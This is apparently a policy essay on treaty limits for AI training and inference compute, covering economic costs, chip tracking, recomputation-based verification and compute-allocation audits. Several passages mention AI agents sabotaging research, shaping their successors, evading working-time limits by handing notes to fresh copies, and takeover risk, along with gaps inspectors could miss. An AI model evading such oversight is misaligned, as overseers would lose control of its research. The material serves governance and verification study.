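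Investors would bear much of the cost. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) describes the biggest public share offering ever, at a valuation of about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. People who pay that much expect better models to bring in far larger sales. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't. He also infers that the company would accept most limits on its pace only if the whole industry did. A treaty would meet that condition, but it would also remove the main reason to expect sales to grow so much.

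Present customers would probably gain from a limit on training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord compares the AI business to software, where a company pays a large sum upfront and then very little for each extra customer. That favours a handful of large companies. If developers put more compute into inference and less into training, each customer costs more to serve and smaller companies have a better chance. A training limit would also let competitors catch up with the leaders, which would tend to lower prices. It would most hurt people waiting for something that current models can't do, such as patients who might have benefited from a drug that a better model would have helped to find.

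### If the ceiling covers all inference

If developers had too few chips to meet demand, they would have to raise prices or ration use. How the cost is divided between developers and customers depends on how much customers cut back when prices rise.

Suppose every developer could keep only 12 percent of its serving chips, the share left to OpenAI under a company-wide ceiling of 10²⁰. If a 1 percent rise in price reduces demand by 1 percent, prices would have to rise about eightfold, and customers would pay developers the same total for about an eighth of the service. If a 1 percent rise reduces demand by 2 percent, prices would have to only triple, but developers would lose about two thirds of their revenue. A government could collect some of the price increase by auctioning permits to use compute, but customers would still have less AI.

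If inference were limited, people who pay little or nothing would lose access first. Ord points out that everyone used to get much the same AI for about a dollar a day, but users with more money can now get longer reasoning and better answers by paying for more inference. A limit would widen this gap, and how much users will pay is a poor guide to what society needs. An advertising agency might outbid a public hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions, or a university laboratory that uses one to search for new materials. Governments could reserve capacity for socially valuable uses, but officials would have to decide which uses qualify.

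Better software would reduce the limit's effect over time. If inference costs keep falling as fast as Ruiloba Portilla estimates, developers could within six to eight months restore today's service with an eighth of the chips. But part of that fall comes from newly trained models, so a treaty that also limited training would slow the recovery. The two limits together could therefore cost more than the sum of what each would cost alone.

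### If the ceiling covers each task

A limit of ten million output tokens per task would affect few people. That many tokens cost about $500 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and almost nobody spends that much on a single question. The limit would not affect ordinary chatbots, and developers would keep nearly all their chips in use on smaller tasks.

The limit would hurt researchers and engineers with the hardest problems, especially in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof took 13,000 times as many tokens as this limit would allow. Companies searching their own software for security flaws would be under the same limit as attackers covered by the treaty, while attackers outside it would have no limit. Safety testers would have to be exempt because they need large token budgets.

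This ceiling addresses the worry about a small group with one dangerous project better than the other ceilings do, but it would not slow mass automation, which consists of many small tasks. Its cost to developers is uncertain. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. The ceiling would hardly affect them if they buy tokens for millions of small requests, but Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue if they run long jobs.

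### Countries that only use AI

Most countries don't train leading models, so they would lose little at first from a training limit. They would keep the services they have and might get them more cheaply. They could even narrow the gap with the leaders. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier while the leaders slow down.

An inference limit would be much worse for poorer countries if it applied to a developer's worldwide operations. Their citizens would then have to bid against richer customers for a fixed supply, under a limit negotiated mainly by the United States and China.

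These countries could run open-weight models themselves. If a country of 50 million people used 1,000 tokens per person per day, then on the assumptions in the table it would need about 430 H100s to run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and about 11,700 to run one with a trillion active weights. These figures are averages, so a service would need more chips at busy hours. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for even the smaller system, because it regulates systems faster than about 100 H100s. It would ban the larger one if all the chips formed a single cluster. A government that had never trained a model would therefore need permission to run a national service. That seems hard to justify as a safeguard against superintelligence, and it would give such governments good reason to stay out of the treaty.

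### How much growth would a limit forgo?

Current revenue is a poor measure of the cost of a limit, because AI's main economic effects may be still to come. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep rising very quickly but think the economy will respond slowly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent.

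Even the lower forecast implies large gains. If advanced economies would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, ten years of growth at 4.5 percent would leave them 27 percent richer than ten years at 2 percent. A treaty that delayed this faster growth by one year would leave them about 2.5 percent poorer in each later year. These estimates assume that a limit would stop all of AI's contribution to growth, so a limit that allowed some use would cost less.

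Other models give much higher figures. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 percent higher by 2030. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* compares a "Tool World" with an "Agent World", in which AI agents do much of the work, through 2045. In some of its simulations, the Agent World economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger. The amount of compute needed to run an agent was one of the two best predictors of the difference. A ceiling on inference would directly limit the number of agents, so under RAND's model it could cost far more than a limit on training. Such results depend heavily on the assumption that agents can replace most human researchers.

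AI 2040 includes an economic supplement and a growth model. Growth is explosive in its scenario even though the treaty slows AI down, and AI 2040 expects growth to be more extreme without regulation. By these estimates, the cost of the treaty is a delay to very fast growth. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, calls the economic model "relatively scrappy", says that the people who built it aren't economists, and lists a model of how the plan would affect AI companies' valuations and profit margins as work still to do.

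The AI policy researcher Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, objects more broadly that the scenario gets much of its economics wrong. He says it assumes that AI spreads through the economy extremely fast, that the AI companies collect nearly all the profits, and that seizing assets and forcing companies to share their technology would barely reduce those profits. The reply rejects much of this criticism, but Moll and Imas give reasons to side with Krier on the speed of growth.

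The objection about profits matters more for the cost of a limit. If companies invest less once they expect governments to take or share the results, the plan would cost more than its model implies. But if AI spreads slowly, as Krier thinks, a ceiling on inference would sacrifice less in its first years, because fewer businesses would depend on AI by then.

### The case for slowing deployment

Some people would see part of this loss as a benefit. AP describes public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods, and an inference ceiling would limit how quickly companies could replace workers, giving workers more time to retrain. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second. At that pace, a company-wide ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would let a developer run roughly 120,000 agents at a time on a large model, about as many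 as a large corporation has employees. Better software would raise that number every year.

A ceiling would also save electricity. The chips allowed under a company-wide ceiling of 10²⁰ would use about 6 percent as much of it as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025. The saving would last only if other companies didn't run the idle chips.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that the resources now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. This is a good reply to the claim that a slowdown would wreck the economy. Builders, engineers and power stations can do other work. Chips built for AI are harder to redeploy, so people who have already paid for them would still lose money.

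AI Futures Project reports a criticism of Plan A by Tom Davidson that gives a safety reason to limit chips that serve customers. He warns of "dry tinder", a large stock of compute that the treaty keeps out of research but that companies could quickly redirect to it if the treaty collapsed. A limit on training alone would let customers pay for that stock to grow. The post suggests a version of Plan A that limits compute more than algorithms, which it describes as easier to enforce. It also estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. Keeping the total stock of chips small would preserve some of that delay even after a treaty failed.

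A general ceiling is a poor way to prevent misuse, however. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. Cutting all inference by 88 percent would block many harmless requests for every harmful one, and criminals with money could outbid schools for the remaining compute.

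## Can a limit on inference be verified?

A government that capped its own companies' inference would give up income and services, so it would want proof that its rivals had capped theirs. How hard that is to prove depends on what the agreement asks a country to show. People often run three claims together, because inspectors would test all of them by watching chips:

- These chips train nothing.
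- No more than a set amount of inference is running.
- No inference serves a forbidden end.

To verify that chips aren't training models, an inspector can check each data centre separately, and a good result at one site holds whatever happens at the others. The chips' outputs should match those of a finished model that the operator has declared, and the site should have too little spare capacity to train another. The inspector doesn't have to judge what anyone used the outputs for.

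An inspector who misses a site will undercount total inference. The inspector also has to know what to add up, which depends on what the limit covers. For a ceiling on each cluster, counting chips is enough. A ceiling on a model requires knowing which chips run copies of it, and a ceiling on a company requires knowing whose customers each cloud data centre serves. A ceiling on each task would require recognising, for example, that the 2.7 million messages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents belonged to one project.

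An inspector can't tell what inference is being used for from the computation alone, because a model that searches a program for flaws performs the same operations for the program's owner as for a thief. The inspector would have to read the prompts and answers, and often learn what the user did next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) describes monitoring every copy of a deployed model as critical to many policy goals, but difficult because inspectors would have to know about all of the inference. The approach it presents as promising is to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely. This can't work for an open-weight model.

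### Why large pretraining is the easiest case

A large pretraining run needs many closely linked chips running for months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 30,000 H100s for nearly four months at 35 percent of peak speed. That many chips leave purchase records, draw about 30 megawatts and need a building with unusual cooling. During training, the chips also exchange updates constantly, which a chatbot service doesn't require.

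Unannounced inspections are more likely to coincide with a long run than a short one. If inspectors arrived on 2 percent of days, they would have an 89 percent chance of visiting at least once during the four-month run, but about an 8 percent chance of visiting during the four days that OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. OpenAI's data centres easily meet that description, so inspectors would be watching them anyway. But the Navier–Stokes run would probably have looked to inspectors like about half a percent of the company's chips generating text for a few days, as many of those chips do all year.

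The easiest thing to verify is that known data centres aren't carrying out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think even this would be difficult, because algorithms keep improving and developers are learning to spread one run across several sites. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

### Where inference runs

A copy of a model needs only a few chips, and separate copies don't have to communicate, so inference can run almost anywhere. Popular chatbots run in large clouds, companies run open-weight models on their own servers, and individuals run smaller ones on laptops and phones.

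Commercial pressure is spreading inference to more sites. Anthony (2026) reports in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled inference racks to telecom companies and shared data centres because new AI data centres take too long to build. These racks need neither a new building nor the cooling towers that satellite analysts look for.

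Epoch AI provides the best public figures on where AI chips are, and Koopmanschap and Barten use them to estimate how many chips could be hidden.

| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million | 15% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, company not traced | 1.1 million | 6% |
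| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 million | 17% |

Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more than 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the 4.5 million chips without a confirmed owner, which would leave roughly a million, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip may not reveal where it is. Satellites may miss sites below 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of only 335 to 1,325 data centres of any kind above that size, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. They also can't rule out that a state could actively conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

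A treaty could do better than outside researchers, since governments could demand records. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would trace chips outside the giant data centres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and is expected to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 chips unaccounted for, based on Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million. If inspectors then followed every new chip from the factory to a registered site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips.

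How much these gaps matter depends on the purpose of the limit. Governments that want to slow the automation of work could tolerate missing 5 percent of the world's chips, because their total would be wrong by about 5 percent. But a few thousand missed chips could be too many if the goal is to prevent one dangerous project.

#### Sixteen chips, and a home computer

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 35 percent of peak speed, those chips would need nearly six years for a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would constrain inference much less. At 10 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would generate about 21,000 tokens a second running a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. In ten weeks they could produce 130 billion tokens, as many as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, and inspectors would have no routine right to see any of it. Processing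 prompts would make this take longer, possibly several times longer, and the model would be far weaker than OpenAI's.

These counts exclude consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only specialised AI chips and leave gaming cards and ordinary processors to later research. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that could run on a single gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The estimate relied on benchmark scores, which can overstate the abilities of small models because developers tune them for the tests. If the lag still holds, a gaming computer will be able to run a model that matches today's best on such tests by the end of 2027.

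But a home computer can't match a data centre on work that needs a lot of inference. At 50 tokens a second, it would need 23 days to write 100 million tokens, the budget for one of the long agent sessions that Liu and colleagues tested. Writing 130 billion would take 82 years. So a treaty could exempt personal devices and still cover most heavy use of test-time compute, but it would not cover people who need only a few good answers from a model they have already downloaded.

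### How inference-only verification would work

The most developed proposals address only the claim that chips are not being used for training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as mechanisms meant to establish that monitored compute only runs inference from permitted models, so it also involves checking which model is running.

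The operator first declares the chips at the site, the models they may run and the software that runs them. It can identify a model without handing over the weights by supplying a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes.

Next comes sampling. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the chips, and the operator commits to a record of its prompts and answers. Only then does the verifier choose at random which answers to check, so the operator can't know in advance which ones have to be right. If a share f of the answers did not come from the declared model and the verifier checks n answers, the chance of finding at least one false answer is:

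1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one answer in a thousand is false, checking 3,000 answers at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This holds whether the site produces a million answers a day or a billion, so checking a large site need not take much more work than checking a small one.

The verifier then reruns the prompts behind the sampled answers on the declared model and compares the results. The same prompt can produce different answers, even with the same settings, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. The software has to remove these differences or allow for them. Recomputation also needs computers that both countries trust. The operator worries that they will leak its model or its customers' prompts, and the verifier worries that the operator has tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure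 "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, might remove the need for such infrastructure, but producing one takes vastly more computing than the calculation itself.

Finally, the verifier has to account for the rest of the site's capacity, since correct answers don't show what else the chips did. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s serves a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. At 10 percent of peak speed, the chips could write about 1.15 trillion tokens a day. If the operator's records show 1.1 trillion, about 5 percent of the capacity, equivalent to 500 chips, is unexplained. In a week, 500 H100s running at 35 percent of peak speed could perform 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's cap on post-training. The verifier therefore needs a precise estimate of how fast the declared work can run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research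 problem. It also needs proof that chips declared idle are idle, for example from power meters.

#### Limiting what the chips can do

Physical restrictions can make small accounting errors less important. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. On the same assumptions, 128 H100s running a model with a trillion active weights would write about 6,300 tokens a second, or roughly 25 kilobytes. A link that could carry 40 times that, a megabyte a second, would still need about 12 days to send one full copy of the weights at one byte per weight. Training across many groups normally requires exchanging data on that scale repeatedly.

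Scher and Thiergart think this would need physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They designed it for text, though, and pictures and video need much faster links.

The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, before they can pass on new weights. Its author thinks either this or recomputation strict enough to leave almost no unverified output would alone probably make training infeasible with today's algorithms. The author guesses that finding algorithms that work despite these restrictions would take at least a year, unless AI sped up the research.

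#### What a successful check would leave open

Rollouts for reinforcement learning complicate the result. The chips that generate them run a model with fixed weights and do no training themselves. Cursor's rollout clusters, for example, had no direct connection to its training cluster. A treaty that covers all training would have to check clusters that could update weights as well as those that generate text.

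The records from a monitored site would also show how many tokens it produced, so a working system could help enforce a limit on that site's inference. The system would not show what the inference was for, because recomputation confirms only that the declared model produced an answer, and it works the same way for a recipe as for a computer virus.

### Where the prototypes stand

Engineers have begun to build parts of a verification system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo's own pilot uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It compares answers using a method called DiFR, which allows for small random differences between runs. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test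 plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes both failures and successes.

More researchers are starting to work on verification. At a May meeting summarized in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Their topics included recomputation, sensors and zero-knowledge proofs.

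Nobody has shown that any of these systems would work against a determined cheater. They are also tiny compared with the fleet they would have to cover. One rack holds a few dozen chips at most, and OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s a year ago. The post on slowing training gives a guess of about a year for implementing the measures it proposes. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

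*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey dated 1 December, concludes that until such tools are ready, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could restart once better tools were available. David claims no expertise, but Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. A shutdown would stop the inference that most drafts are meant to preserve, so how disruptive a training-only limit would be depends heavily on whether verifiers can confirm that data centres are running only inference.

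AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and records of compute use. Inspectors could work well for finding forbidden training at a handful of companies, and they might even discover what a developer's own research agents are doing. They wouldn't reach the thousands of businesses that run open-weight models on their own servers.

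### What the RAND and Oxford reports conclude

The two most thorough reports on verifying AI agreements appeared in July 2025, and both reach cautiously optimistic conclusions. Baker and colleagues, who drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, write that verifiers have to confirm that operators describe their declared uses of compute accurately and that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six largely independent ways to do both, which they call layers.

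| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | logs of what each chip did | untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | traffic between chips, compared with declared work | strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | total activity, compared with declared work | needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
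| Interviews with staff | inconsistent accounts | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | human, cyber and signals intelligence | other countries can't easily confirm it |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, and they found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that a violator could get around chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering could provide some assurance of compliance with little preparation.

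Those three layers probably suit training better than inference, because training a leading model takes many specialists who know about the project, while running a finished model takes few. The report also warns that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its aim. A country could prove that it runs only permitted models while one of them does the research that the treaty was meant to prevent.

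In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification will be. They still conclude that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, though some would first require heavy investment in equipment. They stress that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether it can be verified.

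The two reports aren't fully independent, because the policy researcher Miles Brundage co-wrote both and MIRI's Scher co-wrote the Oxford one. Baker and colleagues also deliberately leave small-scale activities alone, partly to protect privacy and innovation, so their optimistic conclusions don't apply to a ceiling on all the inference in a country.

The newest overview, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), is more tentative. Shih, Song and colleagues sort the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

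### Inference first, or a wider bet?

Researchers now disagree about how much of the effort should go to inference-only verification. Plan A would use it during a pause on all training and bring in verified training later. The AI Futures Project lists the capacity to retrofit data centres for this among its priorities and says some of the work is under way. In a discussion under the forum post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, a verification researcher favours the same order, with inspectors auditing models after the fact until they can check training.

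Verification is easier to start with inference than with training because a model's weights don't change during inference. To recompute an answer, a verifier needs the prompt and those fixed weights. To recompute a training step, it needs the weights as they were at that moment, which can be terabytes of data for a large model, and each step changes them. The verifier must also decide whether the training follows the agreed rules, whereas under a pause it only has to check a model against a short list.

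In a post of 1 December, Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. Lui doesn't call it useless or propose going straight to training verification, which the post describes as arguably more demanding. But unlike inference-only checks, checks on training would let some training continue within agreed limits.

The warning seems right to me, mainly because if governments stopped all training for two years and prepared only for inference checks, they would then have to extend the pause or let training resume without being able to check it. During the pause, nobody could legally fine-tune a model for any purpose, so pressure for exceptions would build. Capability could also keep rising through scaffolds and longer reasoning, which inference-only verification would not limit.

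A defender of Plan A could reply that the plan does intend to develop training verification, and that a pause would give time to do so. The dispute is then mostly about budgets. Amodo points out that some tools serve several rules and others only one. Network taps, trusted computers and better estimates of how fast declared work should run would help to verify both inference and training. Slow links between groups of chips are useful only while training is banned, because they would also impede permitted training. Governments unsure which rule they will eventually agree on would do better to pay first for the tools that serve several rules.

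## Could a limit follow the purpose of the computation instead?

An inspector who watches only the chips can't learn what a computation is for, but the company that started it usually knows. Several proposals from 2026 rely on that knowledge. They limit all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable, whether for pretraining, post-training or inference, but not the compute it uses to serve customers.

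### How much a research cap would slow things down

AI research needs ideas, and it needs chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relation with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems, and C is the compute for experiments. If a company cuts C tenfold and keeps the same labour, progress becomes about 2.8 times slower. But AI agents need compute too. If agents did all the research and the cut also applied to their inference, L would fall tenfold as well, and progress would be ten times slower. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut would make progress about six times slower, which is between the two. A cap that left out internal inference would therefore lose much of its effect as agents took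 over the research.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and puts AI's share below half after allowing for this. The argument assumes that Anthropic did give its researchers more compute, which is plausible because its compute bill has grown fast. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on research compute would limit a major cause of the recent speed-up.

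A model by the economist Li Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), gives a rough idea of the delay. In its baseline, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, half of it goes to capability research, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for that research. On those assumptions, capping capability research at 15 percent of compute would lengthen the 18 months to about 25, and capping it at 5 percent would lengthen them to about 33. If capability research started at two thirds of compute instead of half, the 15 percent cap would add about nine months, not far from Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. They expect even a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put a more durable agreement in place, such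 as Plan A or MIRI's.

### The August options

In their August proposal for the US government, Lifland and colleagues suggested trying four options roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

Under the next option, companies would use at least, say, 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work. That would leave at most 5 percent for research into more capable models, compared with 66 percent in Larsen and Dean's later sample accounts. The government would track capabilities with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally including private tests that companies can't prepare for, and adjust the minimums accordingly.

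To avoid arguments over what counts as safety work, auditors would check only that companies published all the code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to disguise valuable capability research as safety work if its competitors can read the results. Publication would also make flagrant cheating easy to notice. However, if some of the published work did improve capabilities, every developer could use it, including those outside the agreement.

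The third option would keep the newest models out of AI research for perhaps nine months. Lifland and colleagues recommend either this or the minimum shares. They consider the last option the best if governments can run it well. It would cap risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging each company. A company could then choose an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer. Lifland and colleagues admit that such judgments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them more easily than a compute share.

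In Gan's model, the extra safety compute may not have to come from research. Assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51 percent. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one more percentage point. But capability research becomes the better source once it takes more than about 64 percent of a company's compute. Gan notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one leading developer devoted at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers, though that share includes more than capability research. Because the probabilities are assumed, the model is better evidence about where to take the compute from than about how much the risk would fall.

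The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group, proposed a more conditional version in August. It would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Policy would push a company's chips and staff toward customers, new applications or safety work only after the company crossed a threshold. IFP has not set any thresholds yet, and says that AI could still improve much faster than today under its version. This approach would sacrifice less if the risks turn out to be small. But with a threshold based on capabilities, a company may not discover that it has crossed the line until afterwards, which is why MIRI preferred compute.

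### A public account of every chip-hour

All of these rules need reliable records of what a company's chips are used for. Lifland proposed in November that developers publish verified disclosures of how they allocate compute, and a week later Larsen and Dean described how to produce them.

A company starts by logging every job, with the chip type, the hours and the time. For a research job, the log also names the responsible person, the code and the datasets, and links to any jobs or agents that the job started. These links matter because an agent can launch its own experiments. For inference, the log gives the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training.

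The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, and AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Rollouts and internal coding agents count as internal inference, which the company must divide in the same way. Customers' conversations that end up in training data count toward capabilities too. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with invented figures for one company before and after it shifts its compute:

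| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its figures, with its methods, unresolved discrepancies and estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects classed as research that doesn't improve capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry serious penalties. That wouldn't stop executives who were prepared to lie, or staff who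 hid work from them, but a chief executive who had to sign the figures would have good reason to check them.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland says this means confirming that the visible compute is divided as claimed and that no compute is hidden. Larsen and Dean say the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even with those incentives. Companies and auditors have not yet put those measures in place, and Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

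If the error is 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capability research might actually use 21 percent. That would weaken the cap but preserve most of the slowdown. A measurement with the same error would be useless for enforcing a ban on particular training runs, because 6 percent of a large company's compute is enough for a substantial run. Six percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours at 35 percent of peak speed.

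### Making new models wait

A government can also slow AI-driven research by temporarily keeping the best models out of it. The legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The length of the delay matters a lot because models improve quickly. METR reported in November that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 60 to 90 days old can complete tasks between half and two thirds as long as the newest model can, and a nine-month-old model can complete tasks less than a fifth as long. Amodei's wait would give testers time to examine a new model but would slow research much less than the AI Futures Project's nine months. The longer delay would also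 postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two of the project's researchers, posting as elifland and romeo, compared compute caps with deployment delays. They were responding to the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute away from research. They judge caps about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay has longer-term benefits. They consider the choice close enough that political feasibility could decide it.

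Readers of the AI Futures Project's August post raised two problems with the nine-month rule. First, capabilities would build up while developers got no real-world evidence about whether the new models were behaving well. Second, it is hard to say when training ends, which is a serious problem if a developer keeps updating a model after release. elifland and romeo mention a definition that would avoid the second problem, under which a company may use only AI no more capable than its best model was nine months ago. Auditors would then need a good test of capability instead of a date.

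Lifland argues that checking a delay takes nearly the same records as checking a compute share, even though the auditor has to look for only one model. Auditors must confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model, that staff aren't getting its help through the service offered to customers, and that no chips are missing from the accounts. They would also have to check whether staff are using a rival's newer model.

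### Inspectors inside the companies

The AI Frontiers inspection plan, based on a premise from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, relies more on people than on published accounts. According to the article, it would need little new equipment because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments. American and Chinese inspectors could question staff and direct the company's own agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records for violations.

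A limit based on purpose would let governments set rules that they could not enforce by counting chips. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute and ask whether those jobs were capability research. They could also monitor the amount of internal inference, limit how long agents work without a person checking, and forbid agents from starting training runs or approving a release. For post-training, they could measure how much a model improved and allow only certain subjects, such as resistance to misuse or narrow scientific work.

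A company that held capability research to 15 percent of its compute could still hand all of that research to agents and leave nobody who understood it. A limit on agents' working time addresses this problem, but it would need a careful definition. An agent could write notes, stop at the limit and let a fresh copy continue from them, so inspectors would have to check whether a person had really reviewed the work in between.

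Having the company's own agents assist inspectors is a weak point. The company trained those agents, and the rule exists partly because governments don't trust such systems to act as their developers intend. AI systems from outside the company would avoid the first problem, but they would need access to the company's most sensitive files.

### Safety work that also improves models

Many methods serve both safety and capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't define the boundary precisely, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter as long as work not classed as capability work can't improve capabilities much.

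Their broad definition makes cheating harder but could hurt safety research. Under a 15 percent cap, a safety project with some capability benefit would compete for chips with the next large training run, and a company under commercial pressure would probably choose the training run. The August publication rule avoids this by counting mixed projects as safety work if the company shares everything. But a company could then fill its 25 percent with the most commercially useful work it was willing to share. In Gan's simulations, setting a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capability.

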